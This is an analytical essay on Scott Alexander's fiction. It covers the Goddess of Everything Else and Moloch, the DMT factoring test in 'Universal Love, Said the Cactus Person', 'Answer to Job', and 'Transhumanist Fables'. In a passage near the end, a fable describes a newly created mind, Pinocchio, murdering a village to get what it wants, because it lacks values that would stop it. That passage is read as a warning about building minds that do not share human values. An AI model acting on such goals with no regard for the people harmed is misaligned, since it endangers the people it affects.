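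The story mentions in passing "omnibenevolent angels" who will rule over everyone, and they are its nearest thing to an enforcer. One reader asked whether this meant superintelligence. It probably does, or something much like it, since the angels have the same job as the Gardener in the Moloch essay. Alexander doesn't say who makes them or how anyone would make sure they were good.

The other two posts he links fit this reading, since both writers would have expected Cancer to get her extra turn. Robin Hanson's "Specific vs. General Foragers vs. Farmers" counts Alexander among those who hope that a superintelligence will stop unwanted selection. Hanson doubts that anyone is close to being able to build one that would do this well, and he expects selection to continue however rich people become. The other post, "War In Heaven", is probably by Nick Land, whom Alexander argues against in the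 Moloch essay.

In his talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the clearest account of what is missing. He separates two problems that he thinks the Moloch essay runs together. An agreement can end a multipolar trap such as an arms race, because it would help everyone involved. The harder problem arises when some competitor just wants to grow. Carlsmith calls such competitors locusts and imagines them burning a galaxy to reach the next 1 percent faster. Even a machine that wanted paperclips would have a reason to agree not to waste galaxies, but the locusts wouldn't, because they want the burning itself.

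The Goddess of Everything Else solves the first problem three times. She can always offer a better bargain, because her listeners want to multiply and cooperation helps them do it. She has nothing to offer a locust that already multiplies as fast as possible. Carlsmith's answer is to prevent such competitors from arising or becoming powerful, but he finds that frightening too, since it could require control over who may reproduce, settle in space or develop technology. He compares it to Cronus eating his children so that they could not overthrow him.

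He also considers whether a world of locusts would be as empty as people fear. The locusts would still need intelligence to build spaceships, and they would be conscious if consciousness comes with any mind that can reflect on itself. He is less hopeful about love, because the strong can profit from cooperating with one another without being kind to the weak. In a reply to Carlsmith on the EA Forum, a reader estimated that leaving locusts alone would reduce the future's expected value by about 20 percent. The reader thought stronger measures would be necessary if attackers have the advantage in space warfare, but nobody knows whether they do.

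In *Studies On Slack*, Alexander later argued against ending competition completely. "Slack" is the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's word for relief from competitive pressure. Alexander imagines eyeless animals that need three new parts before they can see. Each part takes food to grow and is useless without the other two. Under intense competition, an animal with only one part dies out. With no competition, a few animals might acquire eyes by luck, but eyes would never spread. A LessWrong reader objected that relieving the pressure is easier than guiding the changes, which is necessary because useless mutations vastly outnumber useful ones. People who rewrite their own genomes could choose a direction deliberately, but the result would depend on how well they chose.

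Some of the first readers discussed the same break in religious terms. Jaskologist found the story almost identical to the Gnostic creation myth, in which a lesser god makes a bad world and salvation means escaping from it. Troy compared it with two Christian explanations of evil distinguished by the theologian John Hick. Hick traces one to Augustine, in which God made a perfect world and the Fall corrupted it. He traces the other to Irenaeus, in which the world began good but unfinished, and creatures become perfect by developing the nature they have. Troy thought Alexander's story differed from both because its creatures are saved by leaving their nature behind. That describes the ending well, but the middle is closer to Irenaeus, since the goddess tells the animals that she is fulfilling their loyalty to their mother, not breaking it.

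The story partly answers "Meditations on Moloch". The rats in the essay lose their art because they live on one island. With many islands, art could survive if it helped a colony hold together against its neighbours, but otherwise it would disappear from every island. Competition between groups protects the values that make groups strong. This is more than the essay allows for, but it falls short of what the goddess promises. For other values, the story relies on the essay's hope that some good power will end the competition.

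### The film and the Solstice reading

The YouTube channel Rational Animations released a film of *The Goddess of Everything Else* on 13 July 2023. Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player who makes videos on similar subjects, voices both goddesses, and Robert Miles narrates. The animators added a contrast of their own by keeping Cancer's appearance the same throughout, while her sister resembles first a simple organism, then an animal, a human and finally the stars. Many viewers noticed this and liked it. One also liked that the battle between the goddesses never ends, although it does end in Alexander's version.

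People also perform the story at Secular Solstice, a midwinter gathering of songs and speeches for mostly nonreligious people. *The Goddess of Everything Else (Abridged)* divides it between two readers, one for each goddess, and asks the first reader to make her lines sound "sing-songy". It leaves out the tumours, so Cancer's left hand does nothing until the animals have formed packs. It also leaves out the sentence in which the first bodies multiply far beyond the cells that stayed in the swamp, so the audience no longer hears that cooperation won by producing more offspring. The Goddess of Everything Else still promises that multiplication will lead to her service.

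## Goals and their limits in "Universal Love, Said the Cactus Person" and other stories

The Goddess of Everything Else wins creatures over by offering them more of what they already want. In *Universal Love, Said The Cactus Person* (Alexander, 2015), published four months before her story, a man tries the same approach on two beings and fails. He has taken DMT, a drug that causes brief, vivid hallucinations, and meets a cactus person and a big green bat on a beach of rye beside a sea of strontium. He asks them for the two prime factors of a 100-digit number. The cactus person answers "Universal love" and the bat answers "Transcendent joy", and they answer most of his later questions the same way.

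People who take DMT often come back convinced that they have met real beings. He asks these two to factor a number he can't because he thinks a correct answer would prove they are more than his imagination, and people at home would then listen to what they say about love. Now and then the bat rotates to show an older face that speaks in riddling verse. Finally the man screams at the bat to factor the number, the bat screams at him to get out of the car, and he wakes up and vomits on his bed. After he has gone, the cactus person and the bat compare answers and find that they have the same pair of 50-digit factors, which is correct.

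The story bears on optimization, though it contains no AI, because its characters argue about whether everything valuable can be pursued as a quantity. In "Meditations on Moloch", competitors pursue a measure that leaves out what they care about. Here, the bat objects even though the man has chosen love and joy themselves as his measure.

### The factoring test

A prime number is a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide evenly. Multiplying the primes 101 and 103 to get 10,403 is easy. To find those factors from 10,403 alone, you could divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until a prime goes in evenly, which first happens at the 26th prime, 101. Anyone can then check the answer with one multiplication. The difference in difficulty between factoring and multiplying grows quickly with the size of the number. About 3 × 10^47 primes are smaller than the lesser of the story's two factors.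 Mathematicians have much better methods than trying them all, but nobody could find the factors in their head, so a correct answer would be hard to fake.

The narrator takes the test from a real paper. In *A Methodology for Studying Various Interpretations of the N,N-dimethyltryptamine-Induced Alternate Reality*, Rodriguez (2006) wanted to choose between three explanations of what DMT users report: a new hallucination each time, a private world that one user can return to, or a shared world that exists even when no one is visiting. He drew on trials from the early 1990s in which the psychiatrist Rick Strassman gave the drug to 60 volunteers, a fifth of whom described a world with apparently intelligent beings.

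In the simplest version of the test, a user memorizes a number, asks the beings to factor it and brings back one of the factors. Rodriguez grants that success might only mean DMT had improved the user's mathematical ability. The user can test whether the beings' world persists by asking them to keep the answer until a second trip. Testing whether different users visit the same world takes two people, one to deliver the number and another, who has never seen it, to collect a factor.

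Rodriguez's sample numbers are too small for any of this. He suggests 23,467, which is 31 × 757. Someone dividing by each prime in turn would find 31 on the eleventh try. He kept the numbers short because users have to remember them while heavily drugged, but numbers that short are usually easy to factor by hand. Users also have little time, since a smoked dose of DMT lasts about 20 minutes and they encounter beings for perhaps five of those minutes. Alexander's narrator gets an hour and a half, probably because he took ayahuasca, a brew with an ingredient that slows the breakdown of DMT.

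The number in the story is long enough, but it is a famous one, RSA-100. It is the smallest in a list that RSA Laboratories published on 18 March 1991 as a factoring challenge, and the mathematician Arjen Lenstra had factored it by 1 April. The narrator tells the beings that he wants the answer in order to convince other people. Even if he had woken up with the factors, everyone else would have assumed that he had looked them up, however astonished he might have been himself.

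Gwern Branwen raised this problem in *DMT Factoring Experiment Cost Estimate*, which responds to the story by estimating the cost of a real attempt. Branwen rules out even the RSA numbers that nobody has publicly factored, since theft or hacking would be a better explanation for a correct answer than real beings. Branwen prefers a number of about 800 digits, or one of 400 digits if outsiders can verify how the experimenter generated it. The shorter number would have a factor of around 200 digits, which a memory champion could remember, since the record for digits heard at one per second was 456 in 2015.

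At 2015 prices, $130 bought about 19 doses. If a fifth of them led to an encounter, that would be three or four meetings, and experiments on lucid dreaming suggested that a person would remember to ask the question in perhaps one of those. After adding 30 hours of memory training at the minimum wage, Branwen estimated that asking a single question would cost $370. Even if ten questions went unanswered, the beings might still answer up to 28 percent of the time. Branwen found the sums discouraging and dropped the idea. In 2026, the science writer Burgess reported that Donald Hoffman and Andrew Gallimore had put their own hypothesis about DMT experiences into a testable form.

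A failed test would show little. Rodriguez notes that the user may be too intoxicated to ask, the message may not get across, or the beings may not understand it. Alexander adds another possibility, that the beings understand the request and decline it.

### Is love something to produce?

The narrator is a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results. He tells the beings that if they factor his number, many people will take DMT, some of them will understand the message better than he does, and the world will contain more love and joy. Alexander had defended this general approach to ethics in "The Consequentialism FAQ", which *The Library of Scott Alexandria* recommends to new readers. He writes the narrator as rude but not foolish.

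The bat replies, "Lovers do not love to increase the amount of love in the world." It adds that "John Stuart" is one of the dark satanic mills, a pun on the name of the utilitarian philosopher John Stuart Mill and William Blake's phrase, which many readers take to mean the factories of industrial England. The bat objects that the narrator treats love as a product and wants to raise output. A man who loved his wife because it increased the total amount of love in the world would have to leave her if leaving increased it more.

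A consequentialist can accept part of this. Mill himself wrote in his *Autobiography* that people are happy only when they have their minds on something other than their own happiness. If aiming at joy gets you less of it, someone who wants good results should aim at something else. But the bat also denies that lovers are working towards a total at all, even indirectly.

That is a good account of love between two people, but it doesn't justify the refusal. The narrator is asking for a small favour that might help a great many strangers, which doesn't require anyone to love by calculation. People who love others usually try to help them. Parents don't love their children in order to raise a score, yet they take them to the doctor and care whether the treatment works.

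Since the beings won't act to spread enlightenment, the narrator concludes that they pursue no goals and that nobody could model them as having desires. But the bat later begs him to get out of the car and says it won't factor the number until he does, so it clearly wants something from him. It thinks his plan would lead him away from it.

In its one long speech in prose, the bat describes a driver who has sat at the wheel of his car for so long he has forgotten he has legs. He wants to swim in rivers and climb mountains, where no road goes, and prophets tell him he must get out of the car. He tries every button on the dashboard, drives backwards, and drives with his headlights on at noon. When a sage on a mountain tells him buttons have nothing to do with it, he asks whether an oil change would help. Everything he knows how to do is a way of operating the car, so each new effort keeps him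 in his seat. Similarly, the narrator treats enlightenment as something he can reach with a good enough plan, and the bat thinks the planning holds him back.

Falling asleep is an everyday example of what the bat describes, because trying harder makes it less likely. Still, people can deliberately make sleep easier with a dark room and a regular bedtime. Similarly, a driver who wants to get out of the car can stop it first. The bat may be right that no plan can complete the last step, but plans can still help someone get close to it.

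The narrator's best reply is that the insight never lasts. In his example, a student takes DMT, spends a week raving about transcendent joy, and twenty years later is a slimy lawyer telling the story as a joke at a party. When the bat says that any instant can be "eternally enjoyed", the narrator grants that time may not matter from some point of view, but replies that a person who reaches it for only a moment spends the rest of their life outside it. He compares this to the song about the hole in the bucket, where mending the bucket requires a bucket without a hole. In his version of the parable, everyone who gets out of the car is back in it five minutes later, and he wants directions to a laboratory studying the problem.

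The bat answers that he believes this only because it is written on the windshield. That reply would let the bat dismiss anything people learn from ordinary life, even if it is true. Other people can see, without taking any drug, whether the student went back to his old habits. The narrator may be too pessimistic, however, about whether such effects last. Roland Griffiths and colleagues at Johns Hopkins reported in 2008 that 14 months after taking psilocybin, a related drug, 64 percent of 36 volunteers said the experience had increased their well-being or satisfaction with life. These were self-reports from people who already had spiritual interests, so they show that such effects can last for some people, not that they usually do.

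The narrator's plan also has a gap that the bat never points out. Proof that the beings exist would bring more visitors, but if everybody relapses within days, their awakenings would be just as short. He calls the factors a first step towards a "battle plan" for a spiritual revolution but never says what the second step is.

The last scene shows that the narrator was wrong to tell the beings they were too dumb to help him. They also carry on talking after he has left, so within the story they are real, and the reader gets the proof he wanted. But if they knew the answer, they chose to withhold it. Perhaps they saw that he would have gone home delighted with his driving and never got out of the car, or perhaps they passed up an easy chance to do a great deal of good. Alexander doesn't say which, but he has the cactus person ask about the answer "just out of curiosity", which suggests that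 it did the calculation for no further purpose.

If the bat is right about love, even a ruler as powerful as the Gardener could not secure it by maximizing a score, but could leave people free to find it.

### A creator who counts

In "Answer to Job", which Alexander had published five weeks earlier, on 15 March 2015, God takes roughly the narrator's side. The full text is in Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Powers, complete mental revision, ultraintelligence, posthumanity…*, a themed selection of posts. Job asks why a perfect God made a universe with so much evil. God replies that he did make a perfectly happy and just universe, and then every possible variation of it. When those ran out, he made universes with a little evil, and later ones with an immense amount, including Job's. He wants as much happiness as possible, so he creates every possible being whose life holds more happiness than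 suffering.

The argument depends on God's claim that two people with exactly the same experiences are one person. If that is true, copying the perfect universe adds nobody, and God can increase the total only by making people who are different and somewhat worse off. If identical people counted separately, he could have kept copying the perfect universe forever and never made ours.

Job asks about people who would have chosen never to be born. God answers that a universe is still worth adding as long as they are a minority, but this ignores how much each person suffers. If 90 people each have one unit more happiness than suffering, and 10 people each have 20 units more suffering than happiness, the total is 110 units below zero even though the sufferers are a small minority.

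Job then wonders whether God could have put bodies that only appear to suffer in place of the worst-off people. God won't say whether he did, but remarks that it would make charity a lie and himself a deceiver. *The Skeptical Challenge of the Theistic Multiverse* (2022) raises a similar problem for philosophers who defend God in this way. It argues that if a good God creates every universe worth having, most of them will deceive their inhabitants. Anyone who accepts this and believes in such a God has no good reason to trust that our universe is as it seems.

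In God's perfect universe, bodiless beings sit on lotus thrones and contemplate perfection. Alexander had used that image in "Wirehead Gods On Lotus Thrones" (28 January 2014), an essay about far-future people who rewire their brains to be blissful all the time. He felt contempt for them when he pictured them in dingy rooms but was "pretty okay" with them when he pictured them as Buddhas, although the two futures contained the same amount of joy and differed in little but decoration.

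The essay also shows how hard it is to decide what to count. It quotes a medical report on a woman with chronic pain who could stimulate her brain through an electrode. She did it all day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. At times she begged others to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back. Alexander could not tell how much she was enjoying it and how much it had made her unable to stop.

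### The six fables

Alexander posted "Transhumanist Fables" on LessWrong on 28 May 2013. It retells six fairy tales in a paragraph each, with new endings and a futurist moral.

| Fairy tale | Alexander's ending | Moral |
|---|---|---|
| The three little pigs | The wolf blows up the brick house with a bazooka | Doing better than others may not be good enough |
| The billy goats | A fourth goat, hundreds of miles tall, crushes the troll without noticing | Growth can speed up enormously |
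| Chicken Little | A fox eats the birds, and then an asteroid kills everyone | An idea that sounds absurd can be true |
| Jack and the beanstalk | Jack sells the cow for beans, and he and his mother starve | Don't let huge promises outweigh tiny odds |
| Pinocchio | The puppet murders the whole village to become a real boy | Don't create a mind unless you know it shares your values |
| The frog prince | The frog declares himself a princess and kisses his own hand | The power to change yourself is very great |

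Neither these stories nor "Answer to Job" contains a superintelligence, unless God counts as one. "Pinocchio" comes closest because it is about a newly created mind, though nothing suggests that the puppet is smarter than the villagers. He wants something harmless, but an evil fairy tells him that mass murder is the way to get it, and he has no values that would stop him. The giant goat resembles the sudden leap in machine intelligence that Alexander later discussed in his non-fiction, but the fable is about growth of any kind.

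Jack's fable is the most relevant to the cactus story. Its moral refers to "Pascal's Mugging", a puzzle in which a stranger promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth paying for. Say the cow is worth $500 and the beans have a one in a million chance of bringing a billion dollars. On average the beans are worth $1,000, so someone who always picks the larger average will make the trade, and will almost certainly go hungry. The man on the beach of rye is making a similar bet, in which the chance that the bat is real is very small but the reward would be a spiritual revolution for all of humanity.
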